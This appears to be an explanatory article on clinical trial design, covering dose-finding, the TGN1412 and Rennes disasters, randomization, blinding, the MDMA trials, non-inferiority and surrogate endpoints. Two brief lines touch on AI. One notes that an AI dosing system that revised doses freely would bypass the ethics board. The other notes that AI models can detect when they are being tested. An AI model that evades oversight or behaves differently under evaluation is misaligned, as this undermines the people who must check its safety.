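A better way of finding the maximum tolerated dose helps only if that is the right dose to give. For older chemotherapy it usually was, because a larger dose tended to kill more cancer cells and patients took it for a limited number of cycles. Many newer cancer drugs block a single protein, and once they block nearly all of it, more drug adds side effects and little benefit. Patients may also take these drugs for years, and diarrhoea that is bearable for four weeks can eventually make them stop taking a drug that was working. A trial that counts only severe toxicities in the first month will not detect these milder, long-term side effects.

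The FDA started Project Optimus in 2021 to change the practice. Its 2024 guidance recommends that companies look for the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm by comparing several doses before the trials meant to support approval, preferably with patients assigned to doses at random. It also recommends that they consider milder long-term side effects and how well patients keep to the treatment.

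Finding that dose can be difficult. When the FDA approved the lung cancer drug sotorasib at 960 mg a day in 2021, it required the company to compare that dose with 240 mg. Tumours shrank in about 33% of patients on the higher dose and 25% on the lower. With roughly 100 patients in each group, the higher dose could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 percentage points worse to 20 points better. The approved dose stayed at 960 mg. Small comparisons are better at ruling out a clearly bad dose than at choosing between two reasonable ones. The case for Project Optimus is still strong, because a company that has tested only one dose in enough patients can't know whether a smaller one would have done as well.

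### TGN1412

A notorious first human trial, held in London in March 2006, tested TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero had developed for rheumatoid arthritis and a form of leukaemia. The antibody acts on T cells, white blood cells that help direct immune responses. According to *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm*, T cells normally need two signals to become active, one through the receptor that recognises a foreign substance and one through the protein CD28. TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone.

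In rodents, similar antibodies had mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and TeGenero expected the same in people. According to Attarwala, the company chose healthy volunteers partly because it thought their immune systems would react more safely than those of patients.

Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks. In Sims's reconstruction of the dose calculation, this is equivalent to 16 mg/kg for a person, and the usual safety factor of 10 reduces it to 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, 160 times lower than the human equivalent.

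The margin looked generous only because the calculation started from the monkeys. In a 70 kg man, the first dose of 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg, which produces a concentration of about 18.7 nanomoles per litre of plasma. TGN1412 occupies half its targets at 1.88 nanomoles per litre, so by the occupancy formula, 18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 1.88), the first dose would occupy about 90% of the CD28 on the men's T cells. Sims calculated that if TeGenero had used the MABEL method and aimed for 10%, it would have started at 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of the dose it chose.

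On March 13, staff of the contract research company Parexel gave eight men one infusion each, ten minutes apart, starting at 8:00. The second and eighth men received placebo. The timetable in the Royal Statistical Society's report shows that the last of the six men given the drug received it at 9:00. The volunteers' information sheet stated that staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons", so the intervals were not meant as a safety measure.

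Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men, described what followed in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions, followed by back pain, vomiting, fever and falling blood pressure. The T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another. Within eight hours the men had lost about 97% of their lymphocytes, the group of white cells that includes T cells. Their lungs and kidneys began to fail, and all six were in intensive care 12 to 16 hours after the infusions. They survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and some had permanent injuries.

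The first man may already have been ill when the last received the drug. Attarwala writes that he was, but the clinical record doesn't establish it, since the last infusion came an hour after the first and the earliest headache in any of the six began after 50 minutes. Either way, waiting two hours after the first man's infusion would probably have spared the other five. The planned blood monitoring couldn't have protected them, because an outside laboratory analysed the samples taken at eight hours and the results weren't available while the men were deteriorating.

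### Why the monkeys had not reacted

An early theory was that the antibody bound less well to the monkeys' CD28 because it differed slightly from the human version. Attarwala repeats a claim of differences of up to 4%, but according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*, later work found the molecules identical. However, in laboratory experiments reported in *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (Waibler, Sender and colleagues, 2008), TGN1412 set off a long-lasting activation signal in human T cells but none in macaque T cells.

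The probable reason emerged in 2010. People have many effector memory T cells, which remain in the tissues after an infection and release cytokines quickly if it returns. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that these cells carry CD28 in people but not in the macaques used for testing, so the antibody had nothing to bind to on them in the macaques. Tests in mice were misleading for a different reason, which was that the animals' regulatory T cells kept the reaction under control. *Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice* (Gogishvili, Langenhorst and colleagues, 2009) reports that mice given a similar antibody also released inflammatory cytokines when their regulatory T cells had been removed first.

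A test on human cells might have given a warning. Stebbings, Findlay and colleagues (2007), in *"Cytokine Storm" in the Phase I Trial of Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412*, reproduced the cytokine release in human white blood cells by fixing the antibody in place instead of leaving it loose in the liquid. The explanation for the cytokine release may still be incomplete, as *Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review, argues that researchers have underestimated the part played by the antibody's other end, which binds to different receptors.

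### What the inquiry recommended

TeGenero had foreseen a cytokine reaction and told the ethics committee that the risk was low. According to the Royal Statistical Society, the British regulator's medical assessor did not question the intervals between infusions or the plan for treating such a reaction. The ethics committee asked whether the volunteers' pay was too high but did not ask why eight men would receive infusions within two hours.

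The government appointed an expert group under the immunologist Gordon Duff, which made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). The group concluded that TeGenero had met the regulatory requirements of the time, but that its studies had failed to predict a safe dose. According to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006), the group wanted researchers to use the MABEL method for high-risk drugs, treat participants one after another with time for observation, and consider carefully whether healthy volunteers were suitable. It also wanted regulators to consult outside experts and share unpublished safety results. A solicitor for some of the men called the report "the latest in a series of whitewashes".

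A later trial of the same antibody suggests that the recommendations about dose and timing were sound. Tabares and colleagues reported in 2014 that healthy volunteers were given doses rising from one thousandth of the London dose to 7% of it. The volunteers tolerated the antibody well, and it appeared to activate regulatory T cells, as TeGenero had hoped.

### BIA 10-2474

Ten years after the London trial, a man died in a Phase I trial in Rennes, France. The Portuguese company Bial was testing BIA 10-2474, a tablet it hoped would treat pain and other conditions. The drug blocks an enzyme called FAAH, which raises the level of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The men in London were the first people to take their drug, but Kerbrat and colleagues reported in 2016 that 84 people had taken BIA 10-2474 without severe side effects before the volunteers in Rennes were injured. Those 84 people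 had taken single doses of up to 100 mg or daily doses of up to 20 mg.

The next group of six took 50 mg a day. On the evening of the fifth day, January 10, one man went to hospital with neurological symptoms. The next morning the trial's staff gave the other five another dose without first finding out how he was. He died a week later. Four of the others also developed neurological symptoms, and scans of the affected men showed damage deep in the brain.

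Sentinel dosing would have helped only if the first person had started several days ahead of the rest. The total dose doesn't explain much, because each man had taken 250 mg by the fifth day, and earlier volunteers had remained well after taking 200 mg over ten days. In 2017 van Esbroeck and colleagues found that BIA 10-2474 also blocks several other enzymes that process fats in nerve cells. This may be the cause, but nobody has proved it.

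French investigators criticised the jump from 20 to 50 mg and the decision to continue dosing. Experts convened by the French medicines agency also judged that much smaller doses would have blocked nearly all of the enzyme. If so, most of the 50 mg dose served no useful purpose.

The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007, after TGN1412, and revised it in 2017. The new version covers repeated doses as well as the first. It says sponsors should set a maximum dose in advance, justify it by what the drug is expected to do in the body, and review the data from each group before starting the next. In trials with healthy volunteers, it says they should stop dosing if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe ones. In its comments on the draft, the British Pharmacological Society quoted the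 draft's statement that seeking the maximum tolerated dose "is considered to be unethical for healthy volunteers". The society wanted the agency to put this in the introduction, because it thought too many early trials were still organised around finding that dose.

Under the new rules, the five men in Rennes should not have received their last dose. It is unclear whether skipping it would have prevented their injuries, because they had already taken five doses. A lower maximum dose would probably have protected them better.

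### How often Phase I trials cause serious harm

Disasters like these are rare. Emanuel and colleagues (2015) analyzed 394 Phase I trials that Pfizer had run at its own clinics, excluding trials of cancer drugs. Of the 11,028 healthy people who took a study drug, 64% had a side effect, nearly always a mild one such as a headache. There were 34 serious adverse events (0.31%), none of them fatal or life-threatening, and the researchers attributed 11 of them to the drugs.

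A volunteer could reasonably find this reassuring, but the average doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Everyone in a group takes the same drug, and a bad one can injure all of them, as in London, so it makes more sense to count trials than people. A record of 394 trials without a disaster is statistically compatible with a disaster rate as high as 1 in 130. The true rate is surely much lower, since companies have run thousands of Phase I trials in recent decades and very few have gone wrong in this way.

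The average may also be a poor guide to a new kind of drug. After the London trial, British officials initially based their reassurances mainly on the record of conventional chemical drugs. The regulator then checked and found it had approved only 40 first human trials of monoclonal antibodies since May 2004, according to the Royal Statistical Society. Even a perfect record in 40 trials would be compatible with an underlying rate of one disaster in every 13 trials.

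Patients in cancer trials face greater danger than healthy volunteers. Horstmann and colleagues reported in 2005 that of almost 12,000 participants in Phase I cancer trials between 1991 and 2002, about 0.5% died from the treatment's toxic effects. Tumours shrank substantially in about 11%. That risk may be worth taking for a patient with no other options, but exposing a healthy person to it would be indefensible.

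### Proposals to speed up early trials

American officials now worry more that early trials are too slow. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of reforms that includes the FDA's pilot programme for faster applications. HHS is also funding computer models meant to predict a drug's safety and choose doses before anyone enrolls. The HHS inspector general has asked whether to loosen federal anti-kickback rules on payments to trial participants. Higher pay would speed recruitment, but it could also tempt people to accept risks or hide an illness that should exclude them. According to Fierce Biotech, the National Institutes of Health also plans to change the requirements for ethics boards.

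The FDA has separately proposed a pilot of AI in early trials, including for monitoring safety and selecting doses. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that almost 240 organisations and individuals responded. The biotechnology trade group BIO asked whether a dose recommended by an AI system would require a formal change to the protocol. A system that could revise doses freely would bypass the ethics board. Researchers at Duke University's health policy institute doubted that a pilot lasting three to six months could answer the FDA's questions. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, argues that AI can't remove delays caused by the regulatory process.

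The most ambitious proposal is SURPASS, a five-year programme that HHS launched on September 30 (HHS, 2026). According to *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026), the department is considering ending the traditional phases and wants drug development to work as "a continuous learning system rather than a sequence of disconnected trials". Teams can now apply for funding to develop ways of doing this.

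Doctors for America's *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026) objects that simulated patients and smaller trials could miss rare or delayed harms, and that the government hasn't explained how it will validate the models or audit AI systems that handle safety reports. Faster data could make first human trials safer if investigators had to see the results of each dose before giving the next, which the staff in London and Rennes did not do. But the objection is particularly strong for these trials, because a computer model is limited by what its builders know about the body. In 2006 the builders of a TGN1412 model would probably have assumed that macaques and people had CD28 on the same T cells, and the model would have predicted that the dose was safe.

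## Random assignment, blinding and comparison groups

Suppose the blood pressure drug passes Phase I, and 250 patients with high blood pressure then take it for eight weeks. Their average systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, falls from 160 to 148. This doesn't show that the drug lowered their blood pressure, because the same fall could have happened if the tablets had contained no active ingredient.

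### Why patients improve anyway

People recover from many illnesses without treatment, and those with a long-term illness tend to join a trial when the illness is at its worst, so they may improve even if the treatment does nothing. Part of this effect is easy to calculate for blood pressure, which varies from day to day. Researchers admit only people with a high reading, some of whom had unusually high pressure that day.

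Suppose people's usual blood pressures average 130 with a standard deviation of 15, and day-to-day variation has a standard deviation of 10. Differences in usual pressure then account for 15² ÷ (15² + 10²), or 69%, of the variation between single readings. A person who reads 160 is 30 points above average, but on average only 69% of that excess will last, so the next reading will average about 151, a fall of 9 points without any treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

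Expectations can also affect the results, because people who think they are taking a powerful drug may feel better or describe their symptoms more favourably. This is known as the placebo response. Trial participants are also rarely typical patients. If researchers compared the 250 volunteers with patients who had declined to take part, the volunteers might do better because they were younger or took more care of their health.

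The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an ICH guideline, states that control groups have one major purpose, to separate the effects of a treatment from the effects of everything else. Patients on placebo also improve through natural recovery, regression to the mean and the expectation of getting better. If their blood pressure falls by 10 points and the treated patients' falls by 12, the best estimate of the drug's effect is 2 points.

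### What random assignment does

That subtraction gives the drug's effect only if the two groups would have done equally well without the drug. Otherwise, the result also includes the difference that would have existed anyway. That difference could be any size if doctors choose who gets the drug. Random assignment makes it average zero across all possible assignments, whether it comes from age, diet, genes or something nobody has thought to measure.

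Random assignment can still produce uneven groups in a single trial. If 40 of 200 patients smoke and researchers divide the 200 at random into two equal groups, the smokers will split 15 to 25, or more unevenly, about one time in nine. But because chance made the split, statisticians can calculate how large such imbalances are likely to be and include them in the margin of error.

The statistician Ronald Fisher developed this argument in the 1920s for experiments on crops. Austin Bradford Hill, who brought random assignment into mainstream British medicine, cared more about stopping doctors from choosing which patients got a treatment. Matthews (2026) describes a trial of a serum for pneumonia in which doctors were supposed to treat every second patient. They could see whose turn was next, and some put older patients in the control group to avoid wasting serum on them. Since older people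 are more likely to die of pneumonia, this would have made the serum look better than it was. Hill reviewed the draft results in 1933, and the secretary of Britain's Medical Research Council considered his report so damning that nobody else was allowed to see it, including the doctors in the trial. Yet Hill went on defending alternate assignment in his textbook for another two decades.

### The streptomycin trial

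The Medical Research Council's 1948 trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, is usually regarded as the first modern clinical trial. Crofton (2004), in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*, recalls working on it as a young doctor. Britain had little foreign currency after the war, so it could buy only a small amount of streptomycin. Patients with tuberculosis of the lungs often recovered without drugs, and Hill argued that it would be unethical not to find out whether streptomycin was better than bed rest, the standard treatment.

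The trial enrolled 107 patients aged 15 to 30 with severe disease in both lungs. Doctors sent the details of suitable patients to a national office. Once the office had accepted a patient, it opened the next envelope in a numbered series for that hospital and sex, and the card inside assigned the patient to streptomycin or to bed rest alone. Hill had set the order of the cards with random numbers, so doctors could not choose which group a patient joined.

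Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died (7%), compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest (27%). Crofton gives 15 deaths on bed rest, but the figures in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial* (Armitage, 2009) fit 14. The difference of 20 percentage points was 2.72 times its standard error, so the true difference could plausibly have been between about 6 and 34 points.

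By the end of a year, 12 patients on streptomycin and 24 on bed rest alone had died. Many of the treated patients had improved at first and then got worse as their bacteria became resistant. A doctor who saw only the treated patients could not have told whether the drug had saved anyone.

The patients did not know they were in a trial, which the rules on informed consent would now forbid.

### Drawing up the list

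The simplest way to randomize is the equivalent of tossing a coin for each patient. This works well in a trial of 3,000 people, because the two groups will rarely differ in size by more than about 110. But in a trial of 20, there is a 12% chance of a 14 to 6 split or worse.

Block randomization prevents this. In each block of four patients, two get the drug and two get placebo, and a computer picks one of the six possible orders at random. The group sizes can then never differ by more than two. But the end of each block is predictable. An investigator who knows the block size can work out the fourth assignment from the first three, or the last two assignments if the first two match. Statisticians therefore vary the block size and don't tell the investigators what it is.

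In stratified randomization, researchers keep a separate assignment list, usually in blocks, for each type of patient. The streptomycin trial had one for each sex at each hospital. For the blood pressure drug, researchers might stratify by hospital and by whether a patient has diabetes, since both could affect the result. Researchers can easily stratify by too many characteristics. With four yes-or-no characteristics and 50 hospitals, there would be 800 lists, and a trial of 3,000 patients would have fewer than four people on each, on average. Most blocks would remain unfinished, so stratifying would no longer keep the groups balanced.

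### Concealing the next assignment

A random list doesn't prevent bias if the doctor enrolling patients can see the next assignment. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* explains that a doctor who knows or guesses the next assignment may describe the trial differently to a patient, or be slower to invite one who looks frail. This usually makes the new treatment look better than it is, but *The unpredictability paradox*, a review of randomized and non-randomized trials, reports that it can also hide a real benefit or reverse the result.

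Sealed envelopes are a weak way to conceal assignments, because a determined doctor can hold them up to a bright light or open several at once. A central computer that reveals the assignment only after the patient has irrevocably joined the trial is much better. Concealment is needed only until the patient is assigned, so researchers can achieve it in any randomized trial, even one that compares surgery with tablets.

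### Deciding who is blinded

Blinding protects the trial from bias after assignment. "Double-blind" normally means that neither the patients nor the investigators know which treatment each patient is getting, but researchers use the term loosely, so a protocol should list every group that is blinded.

People who know which treatment patients are receiving can distort a trial's result. Patients who know they are on placebo may drop out, and their doctors may prescribe another treatment to compensate. A nurse measuring blood pressure may record 141 as 139 for a patient on the new drug. A statistician who knows which group is which may prefer the analysis that favours the drug.

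To blind a comparison of a tablet with an injection, researchers can give every patient both, one of which is a dummy. Researchers can often blind the people judging the results even when they can't blind the patients. In the streptomycin trial, the control patients received no dummy injections, but the three specialists who graded the chest X-rays did not know which patients had received the drug.

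### Placebo and other controls

Many ethicists believe that a trial is justified only when there is equipoise, which *The Internet and Clinical Trials* defines as uncertainty about whether any of the treatments is preferable. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that equipoise depends on disagreement among experts as a group, so a doctor with a hunch that one treatment is better can still enrol patients.

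Equipoise is hard to reconcile with giving placebo when a proven treatment exists, since nobody expects placebo to work as well. Under the FDA's guideline, the decision depends instead on how much harm patients would suffer without treatment. Researchers should not normally use placebo if an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible damage. Otherwise they may, provided that patients know the alternatives and nobody pressures them. A short placebo trial in people with mild high blood pressure would generally be acceptable, but a long trial, or one in sicker patients, probably would not.

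This position seems reasonable, but it depends on consent rather than equipoise. The patient knowingly gives up a small benefit for the sake of the research, and the argument fails if the patient hasn't understood that.

Researchers can also reduce what patients on placebo give up:

- In an add-on trial, everyone continues standard treatment and receives either the new drug or placebo as well. This is common for cancer, epilepsy and heart failure.
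- With early escape, patients leave the placebo group as soon as their blood pressure passes a set limit, and leaving counts as a result.
- In a randomized withdrawal trial, everyone takes the drug for some months, and then half switch to placebo. The benefit may look larger than it would in ordinary patients, because people who couldn't tolerate the drug have already dropped out.

An active control is an existing drug that researchers give to the comparison group. Using one avoids much of the ethical difficulty of giving patients a placebo, and doctors can learn how the two drugs compare if the comparison is fair. A sponsor could easily make a new drug look good by giving the old one at too low a dose, or by enrolling patients who had already not responded to it.

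Some researchers use a historical control, a group of patients whom doctors treated in the past. In the 1890s, such comparisons suggested that a serum had halved deaths from diphtheria, but sceptics pointed out that the benefit was much smaller in comparisons between patients of similar age and with similar symptoms. Historical controls are convincing when the outcome without treatment is almost certain and the effect is large. For example, two forms of tuberculosis, one of which infects the lining of the brain, had killed nearly everyone who caught them. When patients on streptomycin recovered, doctors could tell without a control group that the drug worked.

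### Superiority and non-inferiority trials

In a superiority trial, researchers try to show that a drug is better than its control, either a placebo or another drug. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set amount, called the margin. A new drug that meets this standard might be worth having if it were safer or cheaper.

Suppose earlier placebo-controlled trials show that an older blood pressure drug reliably lowers pressure by at least 6 points. The margin can't be more than 6, because a new drug that was 6 points worse might be doing nothing. The sponsor chooses 3, to be reasonably sure that the new drug keeps at least half the benefit. In the trial, the new drug lowers pressure by 1 point less than the old one, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 points better to 2.5 points worse. Since 2.5 is less than 3,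 the new drug is non-inferior. With fewer patients, the interval might have reached 3.5 points worse, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority.

Suppose the patients forget most of their tablets, so the older drug lowers their blood pressure by only 1 point. A new drug that does nothing would also be 1 point worse, with the same interval, so the sponsor could declare it non-inferior to a proven drug.

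The trial in this example lacked what the guideline calls assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A superiority trial that finds a difference shows that it had this ability. A non-inferiority trial usually can't show this, because two drugs will look alike if both worked or if neither did. Researchers have to argue that the old drug worked in the new trial by showing that it consistently beat placebo in earlier trials, and that the new trial had similar patients, doses and measurements and was just as well run.

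Sometimes no such evidence exists. Drugs for depression, anxiety, angina and seasonal allergies often fail to beat placebo even in well-run trials, although doctors have good reason to think they work. A finding that a new antidepressant is non-inferior to an old one may therefore be very weak evidence that the new one works. For other conditions, the evidence is out of date. The guideline's example is clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, whose benefit may have changed since hospitals began reopening arteries by other means.

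Sponsors also have less incentive to be careful in a non-inferiority trial than in a superiority trial. Missed tablets and wrong diagnoses can make the drugs look more alike, which is what the sponsor wants, whereas in a superiority trial such errors usually hurt the sponsor by hiding a real benefit. Blinding is less protective as well, because investigators know that every patient is on an active drug and may count borderline cases as successes.

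The best solution, where it is ethical, is to include a placebo group. If the old drug beats placebo, the trial can evidently detect an effective drug, and the comparison between the old drug and the new one is informative. Otherwise it is safer to require superiority. The guideline is 25 years old, but its reasoning is still sound, and the EMA's draft guideline on non-inferiority trials still refers companies to it.

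### How much the safeguards matter

Researchers have tried to measure the value of these safeguards by comparing trials with and without them. They usually express the results as odds ratios. If 20% of patients die on a drug and 30% on placebo, the odds of death are 0.25 and 0.43, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.58. The further the ratio is below 1, the greater the apparent benefit.

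*Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz et al., 1995) examined 250 trials in pregnancy and childbirth. Trials that did not adequately conceal treatment assignment exaggerated odds ratios by 41% on average, so a treatment with an odds ratio of 0.80 in properly concealed trials would have had one of about 0.47 in the others. Trials that were not double-blind exaggerated odds ratios by 17%.

Twenty-five years later, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) examined 1,153 trials from many fields of medicine for the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They found no average difference in results between trials with and without blinding, whether of patients, the staff treating them or the people assessing outcomes.

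These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the 41% concerns concealment. MetaBLIND also found that poor concealment exaggerated effects, though only by about 10% and with a margin of error that included zero. If a doctor steers frail patients into the control group, that changes how many people die in each group, and blinding afterwards can't undo it.

MetaBLIND's estimates of the effect of blinding were often too imprecise to rule out the older result. Where patients reported their own symptoms, the data were compatible with anything from a 39% exaggeration to a substantial understatement. Its broader comparison of double-blind trials with all others was more precise and was inconsistent with a figure of 17%. But an average effect across many fields can be close to zero even if blinding matters a great deal in some. MetaBLIND also could include only questions that researchers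 had studied both with and without blinding, so it left out any field where they considered blinding essential.

Trials that used both blinded and unblinded methods provide stronger evidence, because the patients and treatments were the same for both. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of such trials in which unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 36% on average for outcomes that required judgement. Another review looked at trials that randomly assigned patients to blinded or unblinded parts, and found that lack of blinding inflated the effects of complementary medicine by 0.56 standard deviations when patients rated themselves. MetaBLIND is therefore not a good reason to drop blinding from a painkiller trial, though lack of blinding is probably less of a worry in a trial that counts deaths.

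### The MDMA trials

Drugs that change how people feel are especially hard to blind. Lykos Therapeutics, since renamed Resilient, ran two Phase III trials of MDMA (ecstasy) as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). All participants had psychotherapy, about half with MDMA and the rest with a placebo.

*MDMA-assisted therapy for severe PTSD* reports that in the first trial, which had 90 participants, symptom scores fell by an average of 24.4 points with MDMA and 13.9 with placebo. In the second trial, 71% of the MDMA group no longer met the criteria for PTSD at the end, compared with 48% of the placebo group (*MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD*). Without a control group, the 48% might have been mistaken for a remarkable success.

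Most participants in the MDMA trials could tell whether they had taken the drug or a placebo. *Adapted Massed Exposure Therapy Enhanced with MDMA for PTSD (aMETEMP)*, the protocol for a new trial in the US veterans' health system, reports that 90% of participants in the first trial guessed correctly. In the second, 94% of the MDMA group and 75% of the placebo group did. Researchers call this functional unblinding. People who test AI models have a similar problem when a model detects that it is being tested.

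A correct guess doesn't prove bias, since patients might have inferred from their recovery that they had taken MDMA. But PTSD scores depend on what patients tell an interviewer. Patients who knew they had received MDMA had reason to expect an improvement, and those who realized they had not may have been disappointed enough to feel worse.

The size of this bias is unknown. In the first trial, MDMA's advantage over placebo was 0.91 standard deviations. A bias as large as the 0.56 found in trials of complementary medicine would account for about 60% of that advantage and leave a modest real effect. This is only a rough guide, because the complementary medicine trials tested very different treatments.

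The FDA's outside advisers raised the problem in June 2024, and the agency declined to approve the treatment that August. Lykos replied, according to Clinical Trials Arena, that it had taken steps to limit unblinding and that there was a "very low likelihood" that unblinding could explain the effect. Flameling, Aday and van Elk (2023), in *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research*, had already found similar arguments from the investigators unconvincing. Lykos may well be right that MDMA has some effect, but its trials can't show how large that effect is.

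The FDA published its rejection letter in September 2025. The agency noted that about 40% of participants had taken MDMA before, which made them more likely to recognize it and to expect it to help (quoted in The Microdose's *FDA makes public its letter to Lykos*). According to HCPLive (2025), the FDA also objected that the company had not systematically recorded effects that might indicate a potential for abuse, and that there was too little evidence that the benefit lasted. Rick Doblin, whose organization founded Lykos, complained of a "moving of the goal posts", according to BioSpace's *With Lykos MDMA Rejection Letter Out*.

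The FDA asked for another trial. The researchers planning the veterans' study criticize the earlier trials for lacking an active comparator, such as a low dose of MDMA or another drug with noticeable effects, which might leave more participants unsure of what they had taken. But if the comparator also helps a little, MDMA's measured advantage will shrink. Before the first session, researchers can also ask participants how much they expect to benefit. Soon after the session, they can ask which treatment participants think they received, before any recovery could influence the guess.

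## Choosing endpoints and the number of patients

Random assignment and blinding make a comparison fair, but researchers must also decide which outcomes to compare and how many patients to enroll. The outcomes they define in advance and use to judge a trial are called endpoints. In the Phase III trial of the blood pressure drug, the endpoint could be blood pressure after eight weeks or the number of strokes over four years.

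Researchers usually choose one primary endpoint, which decides whether the trial has succeeded, and treat the others as secondary. If they measured ten outcomes and picked one afterwards, they could easily pick one that favoured the drug only by chance. They also have to define the endpoint precisely. If the endpoint is stroke, the protocol should state whether a brief episode without lasting damage counts, who makes the diagnosis and how long the researchers will follow each patient.

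### Clinical, composite and surrogate endpoints

The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, defines a clinical endpoint as one that describes how a patient feels, functions or survives. Death, stroke and pain all qualify. These endpoints measure what patients care about, but most people with high blood pressure won't have a stroke in any given year, so a trial that counts strokes must be large or long. Symptoms are quicker to measure, but patients who guess which treatment they received may report them differently, as may have happened in the MDMA trials.

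A composite endpoint combines several events, such as death, heart attack, stroke and hospital admission for chest pain, and counts a patient who has any of them. This gives researchers more events to analyze. Including death also avoids a misleading result that could occur if a trial counted only strokes, because a drug that killed patients before they had a stroke could appear to prevent strokes.

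A composite endpoint can mislead because the events it combines may matter to patients to very different degrees. Suppose 10% of patients on placebo and 8% on the drug have at least one event, and the whole difference comes from admissions for chest pain. The company could truthfully report a 20% reduction in "death, heart attack, stroke or hospital admission", even though the drug prevented no deaths. A composite can also make a real benefit harder to detect. If a drug cuts strokes from 4% to 3%, and researchers add other events that happen to 10% of patients in both groups, they need more than three times as many patients to detect the same one-point difference.

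A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, used in place of an outcome patients would notice. It usually changes sooner than the outcome, so the trial can be shorter and smaller. But a drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient.

### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors whose hearts produced frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats very effectively. The FDA had approved both for certain rhythm disorders, and many doctors also prescribed them to survivors with few or no symptoms, reasoning that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

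In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether this was true. Investigators first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine in each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. If a drug reduced them by at least 80%, and so succeeded by the surrogate measure, the investigators randomly assigned the patient to continue with it or switch to placebo.

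The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989. Echt and colleagues published the full results in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

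The investigators continued testing moricizine and stopped that trial in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't taking it.

The extra beats were probably a sign of a damaged heart and not the main cause of death. The drugs also slow electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in scarred muscle or muscle that is short of blood. Doctors could hardly have noticed this harm without a control group, because some heart attack survivors die suddenly anyway.

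Blood pressure is a much better surrogate, because many trials of several types of drug have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Even so, two drugs that lower it about equally may not benefit patients equally. In 2000, researchers in a large American trial called ALLHAT stopped giving patients doxazosin because those taking it were developing heart failure about twice as often as patients on an older drug, chlorthalidone. Average systolic pressure in the two groups differed by only 2 or 3 points.

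In its draft, the FDA prefers clinical endpoints when they are feasible. It accepts a validated surrogate for ordinary approval. For accelerated approval, a faster route for serious diseases, it accepts a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

### Patients who stop treatment

Once researchers have an endpoint, they must decide how to count patients who stop taking the drug. Suppose 1,000 patients take the blood pressure drug and 200 of them stop because it makes them dizzy. The 800 who continue see their pressure fall by 12 points on average. The 200 who stop see a fall of 4 points, the same as patients on placebo. The drug's effect then depends on the question:

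| Question | How researchers count those who stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if doctors prescribe the drug? | Use their final readings, on or off the drug | 10.4 − 4 = 6.4 points |
| What would happen if everyone kept taking it? | Estimate the readings they would have had | 12 − 4 = 8 points, if they would have responded like the rest |
| How many patients tolerate the drug and reach a pressure below 140? | Count them as failures | 48% if 60% of those who continued reach it |

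An estimand is a precise definition of the treatment effect a trial is meant to estimate, including how it deals with events such as stopping treatment. Under international guidance published in 2019, sponsors should choose the estimand before the statistical method. The first question in the table is usually the most useful for doctors, because some of their patients will also stop taking the drug. The second makes drugs that people can't tolerate look better than they are, and no one can check how the 200 would have responded.

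Researchers should not compare only the patients who kept taking the drug with those who kept taking placebo. The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of the cholesterol drug clofibrate, showed why in 1980. Among men assigned to clofibrate, 15% of those who took most of their capsules died within five years, compared with 25% of those who took fewer. In the placebo group the figures were 15% and 28%, so the gap was not evidence that the drug worked. Men who took most of their capsules evidently differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

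For the same reason, investigators should keep measuring patients after they stop treatment. Otherwise the final readings are missing and statisticians have to guess them.

### How many patients a trial needs

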